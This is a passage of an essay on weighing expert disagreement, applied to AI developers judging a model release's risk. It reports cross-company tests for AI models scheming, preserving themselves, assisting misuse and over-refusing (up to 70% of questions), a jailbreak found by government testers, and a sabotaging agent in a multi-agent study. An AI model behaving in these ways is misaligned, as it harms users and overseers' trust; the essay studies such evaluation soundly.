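If C can check A's premises and see that they support the conclusion, it can rely on the argument itself and has little need to rank its rivals. If it can't, it can still watch how A and B debate. Suppose A offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence B presents, and B never offers one to A's. Goldman thinks this is some sign that A knows more, even to a listener who can't tell whether the rebuttals are true. He gives much less weight to quick and fluent replies, which may only show that someone is a practised debater.

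In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero points out that a good coach would train an expert to respond confidently to every objection, including the ones he can't answer. Grundmann doubts that skill in debate is substantial evidence of expertise. A quack may debate as well as a real expert, and a listener would already need to be an expert to recognize the good objections.

That criticism applies less to C, which can recognize many good objections. Suppose B complains that A tested its safeguard only against automated attacks. C can tell, without seeing any private data, that A would answer the complaint by publishing a month of results from human attackers, but not by saying that it takes safety extremely seriously.

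Silence from A is harder to interpret. A might have no answer, or it might be withholding one that would show attackers how to get past the safeguard. C could ask whether A has given its answer in confidence to someone able to check it, such as a government testing body.

### How many others agree

C could also count the experts on each side, but it would first need to know how independent they are. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may assume independence until he has evidence against it. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. He adds that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he still wouldn't expect a novice to side with the creationists.

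Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that independence is very hard for outsiders to assess. Scientists have to depend on one another, and a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust. Only someone who knows a field well can tell when its members defer to each other too much, which is why critics of climate science find it so easy to allege groupthink. C knows machine learning well enough to notice that three companies have based their assessments on the same test, but it would struggle to tell whether biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on a few leading figures.

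Grundmann still considers agreement among experts the best sign that a view is right, but he sees that the method is circular, since a novice must know who the experts are before counting them. He therefore starts with science as an institution. When science works properly, it admits only trained or talented people, makes them compete openly and rewards rigour. A novice can then assume that scientists are at least minimally competent and go by what most of them think, unless the novice learns that a field has broken these standards, as Soviet biology did under Trofim Lysenko.

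AI companies don't meet those standards when they assess their own models. Assessors at different companies can't examine one another's data, and their employers decide what to publish. C should therefore give more weight to agreement among researchers outside the companies, at least on the parts of the question that public evidence covers.

### What outside assessors say

Degrees and prizes are a simple form of appraisal by other experts, but A and B surely both employ people who have them. Levy finds excellent credentials on both sides of most persistent disputes. He also objects that a novice who relies on appraisers still has to decide which appraisers to trust.

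C can read public safety grades, but these are based mostly on what companies do and publish. Reports from outside evaluators are more useful if they examine a company's reasoning. When METR criticized Anthropic's "very low" rating for automated research, it was assessing how well Anthropic had argued for its conclusion. UK government testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, but they were testing a safeguard, so C could learn something about OpenAI's judgment from their result only if it knew how long OpenAI had expected the safeguard to last.

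Rivals can also test each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's public models, and they published their findings that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviour such as flattering users, assisting misuse and trying to preserve themselves. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed higher-priority instructions, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts or schemed against their users. The companies relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

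Anthropic and OpenAI each reported results that favoured the other. Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models, though it found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following higher-priority instructions but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more mistakes. Which behaviour is safer depends on whether a refusal or a wrong answer does more harm, so developers may disagree about which model did better even when they use the same test.

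OpenAI warned that the comparisons weren't like for like, because each company had more access to its own models and knew them far better. The bigger problem for C is that the exercise compared models, and a company can build a well-behaved model and still misjudge it. C would learn more if the companies repeated the exercise and each first wrote down what it expected the other to find.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators could see what a company had predicted before a test, who had disagreed and whether management had listened. Their opinion would be excellent evidence about the company's judgment, provided they could publish it even when it was unfavourable. If different teams worked inside A and B, however, C would have two appraisals by different standards, so it would help if some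 of the same people worked inside both.

A company might also choose lenient evaluators. Guerrero proposes a public database of experts, listing their credentials, past successes and any history of dishonesty, from which courts or journalists could pick qualified people at random. Developers could choose their evaluators the same way.

### Reasons to mislead

Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Reports funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap could exist without bias, since companies may fund research on the drugs they already expect to do well. But Goldman thinks a novice with nothing else to go on should trust an expert with no stake in the answer over one with an obvious stake.

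Guerrero thinks that philosophers have underestimated this problem. He describes "strategic expertise contexts", in which both sides know that the expert knows more, and the expert's interests differ enough from the listener's to justify some distrust. He distinguishes whether someone is an expert from whether she is saying the truest thing she can. B could be the best judge in the industry and still publish a figure that it doesn't believe. Guerrero argues that an expert's word alone isn't enough to justify belief in these contexts. Even a listener who ends up with a true belief could easily have ended up with a false one.

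Everyone already knows A's and B's interests, so disclosing them does little good. C should instead ask how likely each company would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose A declares 95% of its safe models safe, but also 60% of its dangerous ones. A's statement that a model is safe then multiplies the odds that it is safe by only about 1.6 (0.95 ÷ 0.6), while a statement that it is dangerous multiplies the odds of danger by eight (0.4 ÷ 0.05).

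C should therefore give the most weight to statements that lose a company money or prestige, such as Anthropic's praise of o3. B's 20% figure would be more convincing if B had held back a similar model of its own for the same reason.

Bias from interests that A and B share is harder to detect. Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to protect its funding. If A and B both want to avoid regulation, their risk estimates may both be too low, and C wouldn't discover this by comparing the estimates.

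Sincere experts can be biased too. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi collects experiments in which experts showed much the same biases as novices. Estate agents, like students, started from an initial figure and adjusted it, and people typically adjust too little. Expert programmers, like beginners, tended to test software with data that supported their opinion of it. But experts could have the same kinds of bias as novices and still make far fewer mistakes, so Mizrahi goes too far in concluding that philosophers haven't justified treating expert opinion as evidence at all.

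Both experiments are still relevant to AI testing. An evaluator who hears A's 2% before starting work may settle on an estimate too close to it, and a company may test its safeguard mainly with attacks it expects to stop. C can ask whether A's evaluators wrote down their own estimates before hearing A's, and who chose the attacks.

### Track records when nothing has happened yet

Track records may be a novice's best evidence, according to Goldman. Almost nobody today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. A novice can recognize this without learning any astronomy, and can then give some credit to people the astronomer has trained or recommends.

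Grundmann notes that this works only in fields that make predictions, and only when a novice can check the results. Levy adds that success can be hard to recognize. If a mechanic replaces your brake pads and they work, you know he can fit brake pads, but not whether you needed new ones. Likewise, if B delays a release for six months to strengthen its safeguards and nothing goes wrong, C can't tell whether the delay prevented a disaster or was unnecessary.

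Rivals' judgment is hardest to compare when the event has never happened. Suppose one company's estimate of the chance of catastrophe per release is ten times another's. Each safe release slightly favours the lower estimate. The table shows how many comparable releases in a row would have to be safe before the record favoured the lower estimate by ten to one.

| Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Safe releases needed |
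|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 255 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2,558 |

Twelve safe releases would be good evidence for A's estimate of 2%, but only if they were comparable. If each model is much more capable than the last, a dozen safe releases of weaker models are weak evidence about the next one. And if the companies' estimates were 0.1% and 1%, C would have to wait decades to find out which was more accurate.

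If the true risk of a catastrophe is 1% per release, there is a 61% chance that 50 releases will pass without one. A company that had always put the risk at zero would then have a better forecasting record than one that had always correctly put it at 1%.

C can learn much faster from near misses. In the earlier breakdown, A gave a 5% chance that the model could cause a catastrophe and its safeguards would fail (50% × 10%), while B gave 40% (80% × 50%). A also thought somebody would then prevent the catastrophe 60% of the time, and B thought 50%. So A expects a near miss in 3% of such releases, and B expects one in 20%.

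If ten similar releases pass without a catastrophe and C counts only catastrophes, the record favours A by about 7.6 to 1. If C also learns that in three of the ten, the safeguards on a dangerous model failed and somebody stopped the damage in time, the record favours B by about 12 to 1. If C instead learns that there were no such failures, it favours A by 99 to 1. Near misses are informative here because A and B disagree most about safeguards. They are less informative if companies conceal them, and C would have to be sure that a failure could have led to a catastrophe.

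Short-term predictions can help too. Before A releases its model, A and B could each say how likely it is that outside testers will break a certain safeguard within a week, or that the model will complete a certain hacking task. Suppose A gives each of ten such events a 10% chance and B gives each a 60% chance, so A expects about one to happen and B expects six. If four happen, A has underestimated the danger by a factor of four and B has overestimated it by half. C would then have some reason to think that the true level of such risks is between A's and B's estimates.

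C should also look at what Guerrero calls a record of epistemic integrity. Warning signs include picking out favourable data, misrepresenting opponents, refusing to disclose methods and repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation. C can check for most of these even before any prediction can be tested. Guerrero thinks a novice ideally needs both kinds of record, since a company could be honest or competent without being both.

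### When good records mislead

Even an accurate record can be too short to show which developer judges risk better. Suppose B gets 80% of yes-or-no predictions right and A gets 65%, with independent errors. After five predictions each, A has an 18% chance of having the better record and a 24% chance of being tied with B.

Huang shows in *Track Records* how relying on short records can harm a whole community. In her computer simulation, scientists try to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In every round, each scientist tosses the coin once, updates her opinion with some random error and sees exactly how well everyone has predicted the tosses so far. In one version, the scientists form their opinions only from their own tosses. In another, they also move towards the average opinion of those with the best records, and some scientists move further than others.

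Averaged over 600 runs, advice from the best predictors made the group less accurate. It also made a scientist's standing in the group a much poorer guide to how accurate she was.

Huang explains that some scientists have good records early on through luck, and the others move towards their opinions. Once everyone has similar opinions, nobody can tell who is right, even from a long record. For example, if a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who puts the chance of heads at 70% will predict the tosses hardly any better than someone who puts it at 72%.

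When the scientists waited until the 51st round to take advice, the group became much more accurate. It improved only modestly when half of them chose their advisers at random. Huang admits that people often can't wait, and that nobody has much reason to volunteer for random advisers. She also discusses a model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman with a more optimistic result, in which people slowly learn whom to consult and how many advisers to have, and the group ends up relying on its most reliable members.

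AI companies follow one another closely and have made few predictions that anyone can check, so the mechanism seems likely to apply to them. This is true even though the risk of an AI model is much harder to estimate than the bias of a coin, and changes with every model. If A and B had both moved their estimates towards those of a company that was lucky last year, their records would soon look alike. C would learn more about their judgment from estimates that they had written down before reading anyone else's.

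### Should C give up?

Levy thinks philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice's problem. He accepts that people use all of Goldman's kinds of evidence, and that they are right to, but he argues that this evidence can only extend trust they already have and can't establish it. If two people check experts' credentials, the one who already trusts well-known universities will trust a reliable scientist who works at one, while the one who already trusts a sceptical think tank will trust the unreliable experts it recommends.

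Levy argues that to do better, a novice would have to judge whether a consensus formed properly, whose funding distorts their work more, and which past successes were genuine. Answering these questions takes expertise, so a novice who answers them makes much the same mistake as Ballantyne's trespassers.

C can fairly reply that it isn't a complete novice. Levy concedes that judging between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out, and that the judge can build on whatever the experts agree about. C can also run some of A's published tests on A's public model. If C gets the same results, it has a reason to trust A's testing that doesn't depend on A's reputation.

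Levy also argues that if a track record were easy to check, people would already have used it to end the dispute. That is plausible for climate change, which people have argued about for decades. Disputes about a new AI model are different, because much of the relevant evidence is secret or doesn't exist yet. A and B could settle some of their disagreement next month by running a test and showing C the result. Levy's pessimism is more convincing on subjects that C knows little about. If A and B disagree because their biologists disagree, C may be no more able than any other novice to tell who is right.

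Levy instead recommends making signs of trustworthiness more reliable. When towns grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally, societies developed substitutes such as trade associations and food laws. AI companies could similarly publish predictions before tests and use the same evaluators. This would make Goldman's evidence more useful, so the two philosophers' advice is easier to combine than Levy suggests.

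C doesn't have to be certain which company is the better judge. If C takes a weighted average of the two estimates, giving B's 20% only a sixth of the weight brings C's own estimate up to the 5% limit, so C should hold the model back unless the evidence strongly favours A.

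## Can a developer trust its own view of where it ranks?

Company C could compare A and B as an outsider because it had no estimate of its own to defend. A and B have to rank themselves against each other while they disagree about the release, and probably about many other things. Each could study the other's opinions, find them full of mistakes and conclude in good faith that it is the better judge.

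### Ann and Beth

Elga describes two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum, Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these too. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks she is more likely than Beth to be right if they disagree about it. Ann therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer, Beth can reject Ann as a peer for the same reason, and the equal weight view doesn't require either of them to do otherwise.

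Elga uses the example of Ann and Beth to answer the complaint that his view would make people spineless. If every clever, well-informed friend were a peer, we would have to suspend judgment on almost everything controversial. He replies that such friends often aren't peers. You can judge how well a friend would multiply 5,243,324 by 922 from her training and past results, without having any opinion about the answer. Political questions are harder to separate from one another, so Ann can't judge Beth's reliability on one of them without using her own answers to the others.

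AI developers could easily end up in the same position. Suppose A thinks that preventing misalignment is mostly an engineering problem, that progress will be slow enough for developers to fix faults as they appear, and that rivals would release a similar model if A waited. B thinks that the problem is far from solved, that progress is very fast, and that rivals would wait if somebody else waited first. When each sets aside the question of the release and asks how good a judge the other is, it finds the other wrong on all three points.

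Each developer can then rank the other lower and keep its own estimate. Elga says that if a friend has been wrong often enough about related questions, her disagreement should make you more confident. An even worse result is that A could take B's 20% estimate as mild reassurance that the release is safe.

Elga denies that he is telling people to ignore disagreement. He says they should still listen to opposing arguments, and should usually shift their views further than they do, because most of their friends disagree with them on only some related questions. But he accepts that in practice people will defer most to advisers who already think much as they do.

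A company can discount its own past opinions in the same way. Elga asks how much your old opinion should count if you have just rejected a theory you accepted years ago. It should count for a lot if you have changed your mind about little else, but for very little after something like a religious conversion, because you now think your past self was wrong about all the related questions too. Suppose A would have put the risk of such a release at 15% three years ago, before it had anything to sell. If its whole outlook has changed since then, A will think its old assessors were poor judges. They may have been, but A would think so even if success had merely made it complacent.

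### One dispute or many?

Elga considers the objection that Ann isn't entitled to assume she is right about souls and rights, since Beth disputes those too. Perhaps Ann should treat all the disputed issues as a single question and ask who would be more likely to get it right, setting aside both women's opinions on those issues. Ann could then no longer count Beth's views on souls and rights against her.

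Elga replies that Ann would have no opinion of Beth left. If you know Jennifer Lopez from meeting her and from the tabloids, you can say what you would think of her without the tabloids. But you can't say what you would think of her if you set aside the facts that humans have bodies and that the Earth exists, because too many of your other beliefs depend on them. Ann's views on the cluster are a large part of her ethical outlook. She may know that Beth is good at mathematics, but whether mathematical ability makes someone better at ethics is one of the things she would have to set aside. Elga concludes that there is no fact about how Ann would rank Beth on the whole cluster, so his view doesn't require her to suspend judgment about those issues.

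Simpson doubts that so little would remain. Some intellectual virtues help in every field, and he takes certain people more seriously on religion, despite deep disagreement, because he knows they are thoughtful and well informed. He also argues that Elga draws the wrong conclusion even if nothing remains. If Ann can't tell whether Beth is her peer or her inferior, she should stay agnostic about Beth's rank. She can't go back to judging Beth by her own answers, because not knowing Beth's rank isn't a reason to rank her lower.

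Simpson adds that Elga's advice seems backwards, because Ann has to take notice when a political ally disagrees with her on a detail but can ignore someone who thinks her whole outlook is mistaken. Likewise, A would reconsider its 2% estimate if another optimistic company said 4%, but not when B says 20%. The industry could divide into camps whose members adjust their estimates only in response to one another.

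Simpson doesn't welcome the alternative, that people should become less sure of many beliefs they care about. He points out that such beliefs are part of a person's identity, and that spirited debate between committed opponents may benefit everyone. A company might similarly say that its staff joined because they share its outlook. But Simpson admits that none of this makes the beliefs more likely to be true, and A needs an accurate estimate more than a distinctive one.

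Another reason to treat the cluster as one dispute is that counting its questions separately can make a developer overconfident. Suppose A and B disagree on nine yes-or-no questions, and A is 70% sure it is right about each. If the questions were independent, A could be 90% sure of being right about most of them. But if both companies' answers to all nine follow from their views on how hard it is to prevent misalignment, then A is right about all nine or about none. It should be only 70% sure that it has the better record, and even that figure comes from trusting its own side of the dispute, which is bootstrapping.

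Elga may still be right that Ann can't rank Beth neutrally. But A and B probably have more in common than Ann and Beth do. Both developers use many of the same tests, hire from the same pool of people and largely agree about what happened in past incidents. Elga concedes that if Ann and Beth shared much of their outlook and disagreed only about abortion and a few closely linked issues, Ann might have to count Beth as a peer or nearly one. On his view, A would then have to give B's estimate a lot of weight.

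Events also settle some of the questions that divide A and B. If B predicted two years ago that models would soon find serious software flaws by themselves, and A predicted that they wouldn't, A can count the result in B's favour without taking sides on anything still in dispute. So A may judge B by its answers to related questions, but only questions that both companies agree are settled.

### Can disagreement show that a rival isn't a peer?

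*Conciliation and Peer-Demotion in the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2012) describes conciliation as proportional to your trust in a peer, but a long series of disagreements might reasonably change that trust.

Begby (2021), in *The Problem of Peer Demotion, Revisited and Resolved*, agrees that a disagreement isn't evidence that you are right and the other person is wrong. He argues that disagreement can still lower your confidence that the two of you are equally reliable, until you can no longer rationally believe it.

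Suppose A considers only three possibilities: both companies are right 90% of the time, A is right 90% of the time and B 60%, or the reverse. A starts out 80% sure that they are equals and gives each of the other possibilities 10%. Two independent judges who are both right 90% of the time should disagree on only 18% of yes-or-no questions, while an unequal pair should disagree on 42%. If A and B disagree on five questions out of ten, A's confidence that they are equals should fall to about 25%, and the other two possibilities should rise to about 38% each.

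A now has good reason to doubt that B is its peer. But it has no more reason than before to think that B is the worse judge, and A's chance of being right in their next disagreement is still 50%. Begby's argument therefore doesn't justify A in favouring itself unless A has other evidence about which company is the worse judge.

A difference between the companies doesn't provide that evidence by itself either. Lougheed (2019) discusses Catherine Elgin's suggestion that two scientists with equal abilities can be peers while reasoning in different styles. He objects that the difference in style could explain away their disagreement, so they probably aren't peers. Perhaps B's assessors focus on the worst thing a model could do and A's on what it usually does. That would explain why B's figure is higher, but A would still need to find out which focus produces better estimates.

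### How people weigh advice

Psychologists have measured how far people move towards an adviser's answer. In a typical experiment, participants answer a question such as how many calories an orange contains, see somebody else's answer and then give a final one. If a participant says 60, sees 100 and settles on 70, she has given the advice a weight of 25%.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured such weights in three studies and people's willingness to pay for advice in a fourth. Participants gave advice less weight than their own opinions. They also formed views of their advisers quickly and revised them unevenly, so an adviser could probably lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter on this research, notes that participants gave advice less weight than the best strategy would have, so they weren't just being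 sensibly cautious about worse judges.

In *Receiving other people's advice*, the more knowledgeable participants gave less weight to advice. That makes sense if they knew more than their advisers, but it would be a dangerous habit for a developer that knows how to build models but not how to judge their risks.

Having more advisers helps less than it should. Yaniv (2012) reports that participants gave other people's opinions about the same total weight whether there were two, four or eight of them. If eight independent advisers are each as good as you, your own opinion should get only a ninth of the weight. A company with the participants' habit would give B's side little more weight if six more rivals joined it.

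One explanation Yaniv offers is that people know their own reasons but not other people's. This probably applies even more to AI companies, because they keep so much of their evidence secret. A's managers may have read hundreds of pages of A's own assessment but only a summary of B's. But the experiments tested individuals on questions with known answers, and *Context of advice* says that discounting depends heavily on how difficult the task is. Companies seem likely to favour their own estimates too, but not necessarily to the same degree. A company can also write a rule in advance for weighing advice, which participants rarely do.

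### Treating unequal partners as equals

People who decide together often make a different mistake, which is to weigh their opinions too equally. In *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) gave pairs of people in Denmark, Iran and China a visual task and compared the estimated weight each person gave their partner's opinion with the best possible weight. Partners gave each other nearly equal weight however much they differed in skill, even when the researchers told them about the difference and even when they could earn money by being more accurate together.

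The review *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that treating everyone as equal may help people avoid conflict or share responsibility for hard decisions. Someone who takes advice privately has less need to do these things, which might explain why the two kinds of experiment found different habits. If B is a much better judge than A, both habits, favouring oneself and treating others as equals, lead A to give B too little weight.

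*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes the harm this can do. In an experiment by Bahrami and colleagues, two people each judged a briefly shown image, then discussed their answers if they disagreed. Pairs did better than their better member when the two had similar eyesight for the task, but not when their eyesight was very unequal.

The explanation is that people communicate their evidence and its reliability together, as a single level of confidence. Suppose each person sees a signal obscured by random noise and reports its strength divided by their own usual amount of noise. Their partner can't tell a strong signal that a poor observer saw from a weaker one that a good observer saw. If the pair simply adds the two reports, its sensitivity is

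(s₁ + s₂) ÷ √2

where s₁ and s₂ are the sensitivities of the two people. The pair beats its better member only if the weaker person's sensitivity is more than about 41% of the stronger's.

The table applies this formula to a judge who is right 90% of the time when judging alone. It assumes independent errors that follow a bell curve.

| Weaker judge alone | Pair that adds its reports | Pair that weights them by skill |
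|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% |
| 80% | 93% | 94% |
| 70% | 90% | 92% |
| 60% | 86% | 90% |

A partner who is right 60% of the time lowers the pair's accuracy to 86%, but would help very slightly if the pair knew how little weight to give him.

*The role of metacognition in human social interactions* reports that pairs of unequal ability stopped losing accuracy when they communicated confidence through a non-verbal system provided by the experimenters. But equal pairs gained less from this system than from talking freely. Developers might likewise benefit from exchanging numerical estimates in a fixed format when they suspect a large gap in ability, and from talking at length when they don't. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* notes that partners' confidence ratings tend to converge over repeated trials, so a gap could be harder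 to notice between developers who have long worked together.

These findings apply best to developers that write a joint assessment or agree on a common standard. A can release its model without B's consent, so it has little need to preserve harmony by treating B as an equal, and is probably more likely to discount B's advice.

### Do teams of AI agents ignore their experts?

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in teams of language models. In one task, four models discussed how to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One of the four had the correct ranking and the reasons for it. After four rounds of discussion, the majority view became the team's answer.

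The teams' error was 79% higher than the expert's alone when they weren't told who the expert was and 82% higher when they were. In a similar task about a disaster at sea, the figures were 56% and 59%. In both tasks, the difference between being told and not being told was well within the margin of error. Larger teams did worse relative to their experts. On two of the three tasks of this type, teams did better when the other members deferred to the expert and worse when they proposed compromises, though this correlation doesn't prove that compromise caused the errors.

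The paper wrongly claims that teams lost up to 41.1% on standard AI tests even when they knew who the expert was. That figure comes from teams that didn't know, and it compares them with an ideal team that always picks a member with the right answer if there is one. Teams that knew which member was best on each question beat their best single model on four of the five tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, they scored 36%, against 29% for the best model. This comparison favors the teams, because the best model working alone got no such hint. The informed teams still fell short of the ideal team by between about 4% and 24%, which suggests they made some use of their experts, though imperfectly.

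The survival tasks are better evidence of the problem, but they used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which were small, old models by 2026, so they are weak evidence of how companies behave. Pappu and colleagues say that human teams, unlike the AI teams they tested, reliably perform as well as their expert once they know who the expert is. But Mahmoodi and colleagues found that people ignored what they knew about differences in skill. Perhaps the results differ because an expert on survival can explain why a team needs oxygen more than matches, while somebody who saw a faint image can only report seeing it. If that is right, B would persuade A more easily by showing its reasoning than by proving that it is the better judge.

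Compromise also had an advantage, because the team's performance hardly suffered when the researchers told one member to sabotage the ranking. A developer that suspects a rival of publishing misleading estimates has a similar reason not to defer to it completely, even if the rival appears to be its superior.

### When you aren't sure who is better

Doubt about a ranking makes the ranking matter less. Suppose exactly one of A and B is right in each dispute, and whichever is the better judge is right 75% of the time. A thinks it 60% likely that B is the better judge. A's chance of being right is then

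0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.45

A thinks B is probably its superior, but A should respond almost as it would to a peer. The next table gives A's chance of being right for other levels of doubt and gaps in ability.

| A's confidence that B is superior | Superior right in 60% of disputes | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 48% | 45% | 42% |
| 75% | 45% | 38% | 30% |
| 90% | 42% | 30% | 18% |
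| 100% | 40% | 25% | 10% |

If A weights each estimate by that company's chance of being right, its own estimate of 2% gets a weight of 45%. The combined risk is then 11.9% by plain averaging and 7.5% by the geometric mean of the odds. If A had been certain that B was the superior, the results would have been 15.5% and 11.8%.

The same doubt limits how far A can favour itself. Suppose A thinks it is probably the better judge, and the better judge is still right in 75% of disputes. With plain averaging, even if A were certain that it was the better judge, B's estimate would keep a quarter of the weight, and the combined estimate would be 6.5%, above A's 5% limit. With the geometric mean, A could release the model only if it were at least 74% sure that it was the better judge.

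The first row of the table supports the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's tentative view that unknown rank calls for the same response as peerhood. If A has no idea which company is the better judge, its chance of being right is 50%, however large the gap might be. But this holds only if A thinks B is as likely to be better by any given amount as to be worse by that amount. Suppose A thinks it equally likely that B is slightly worse and would be right in 40% of their disputes, or that B is far better and would be right in 90%. A still can't say which company is better, but its chance of being right is only 35%.

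A can also learn more from a single dispute with a rival of unknown rank than from one with a known peer. If A is certain that B is its peer and B wins a dispute, A should keep giving B even odds. If A has no idea of B's rank and the superior wins 75% of disputes, one win for B should make A 75% sure that B is the superior. A's chance of winning the next dispute then falls from 50% to about 38%.

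Elga could object that having no determinate opinion of B isn't the same as giving B even odds. Ann might have no probability for Beth's being the better judge. We could represent this by letting A's weight for B range from 20% to 80%. Plain averaging then puts the risk between 5.6% and 16.4%, and the geometric mean puts it between 3.3% and 13.2%. Only the second range extends below A's limit, and neither includes A's original 2%. Even if Elga is right about Ann, the lack of a ranking wouldn't justify A in ignoring B's estimate.

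### Whom to trust about whom to trust

A could ask another developer, D, which company is the better judge. But A would then need to know how good D is at ranking companies, so it might ask E about D, and then someone else about E. If A always needed a better judge to approve its choice of judge, it could never choose one.

Each further step usually matters less. Suppose D is right about rankings 80% of the time if it is good at them and 50% of the time if it isn't, and A thinks the two are equally likely. If A had no view before and D says that B is the superior, A should be 65% sure that D is correct. Assuming again that the superior is right in 75% of disputes, A's chance of being right about the release is 42.5%. Then E vouches for D, and A becomes 80% sure that D is good at rankings. A's confidence that B is the superior rises to 74%, and its chance of being right about the release falls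 to 38%. With plain averaging, D's opinion raised A's risk estimate from 11% to about 12.4%, and E's raises it to only 13.2%. A can stop asking once no plausible answer would move its estimate across the 5% limit.

A still has to trust its own judgment in choosing D. That is less suspicious than trusting its own 2% estimate, if A chooses D before learning which side D is on. A should also ask how D ranked B. If D rates B highly because D also thinks the risk is 20%, D has given a second opinion on the release rather than independent evidence about B. Ann would have the same problem if she asked a political ally to rank Beth.

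The case is more troubling if A consults B about the ranking. Suppose A thinks they are peers, equally likely to be right in a dispute, but B says that B would be right 80% of the time. If A gives B's opinion on this equal weight too, it should put B's chance at 65%. But A now thinks B is its superior, so it should give B's opinion 65% of the weight, which raises B's chance to 69.5%. If A keeps reweighting this way, the figure settles at about 71%. If B had claimed that it would be right in every dispute, A would end up deferring to B completely, solely because of B's claim about itself.

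*Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem* raises a problem similar in structure to the charge that conciliation defeats itself, but most replies to that charge do not solve it. Elga, for example, exempts his own principle from conciliation, but it is hard to see how a claim such as "B is A's peer" could also be exempt, because it is an ordinary factual claim that somebody could test.

A can avoid the spiral by treating AI risk and the ranking of AI companies as different subjects. B may be A's peer at judging the danger of a release but not at judging how good B is, where B has an obvious interest in the answer. If B would call itself the better judge 95% of the time when that was true and 90% of the time when it was false, its claim should raise A's confidence that B is the better judge only from 50% to 51%.

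## Should a developer act on its own judgment while others still disagree?

Suppose A has heard the other developers out, judged as well as it can how it ranks against them, and adjusted its risk estimate to 4%, just under its limit. B, C, D and E have done the same and still put the risk above 5%. A can release the model without anyone's permission. Its belief may be reasonable, but acting on it will affect the four companies that disagree and everybody else.

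### The model behind the unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues start from the winner's curse, a problem with auctions. Every bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the bidder with the highest estimate wins. If the average estimate is about right, the winner pays too much. The unilateralist's curse works the same way, except that nobody is trying to make a profit. Each of several agents can take a step alone, each wants to take it only if it would do more good than harm, and the step has the same value whoever takes it.

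In the model, the step has a true value V*, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each of N agents estimates V* with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive. F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. An agent wrongly favours a harmful step only if its error is larger than −V*, so the probability that at least one agent takes the step is

P = 1 − F(−V*)ᴺ

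Suppose the errors in agents' estimates of a step's value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the step is actually worth −1. A single agent would take the step 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent takes it rises to 29% with two agents, 58% with five, and 82% with ten. A group is much less likely to go wrong on a beneficial step, because only one agent has to recognize it.

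Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as the reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, a 1785 result about majority votes. If voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, but the group's most optimistic member becomes less reliable.

The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one agent can block something. In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. If a pause in AI development works only when every developer joins, the least worried developer can block it by refusing. And if every developer had a veto over every release, the most worried one would decide whether each release went ahead.

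Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have done this and hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that superintelligence development may follow the same pattern, with the least cautious actor determining the outcome.

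### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which agents who care about the common good and can each act alone should become less likely to do so. They should hold back enough that, if everyone followed the principle, the group would no longer act too often. The principle also applies to blocking a step alone.

One way to follow the principle is to talk with the others first. If A shows them its test results and they explain their worries, the disagreement may disappear. But talking takes time, and a developer may not know who else could take the step. Sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous step, as when a scientist wonders whether to publish a way of making a virus more contagious. People can also know the same facts and still disagree.

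Another remedy is for each agent to adjust its own estimate, as a sensible bidder does by offering less than she thinks the item is worth. A should ask how good the release is likely to be if A turns out to be the most optimistic of all the developers. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an agent's estimate should be before it acts, assuming that the true values of possible steps follow a bell curve around zero, with the same spread as the errors in the estimates. An agent should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54 when one other agent could also act, or above 1 when three others could. Agents can apply this remedy without communicating, but each has to know roughly how many others there are and how they will behave. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this.

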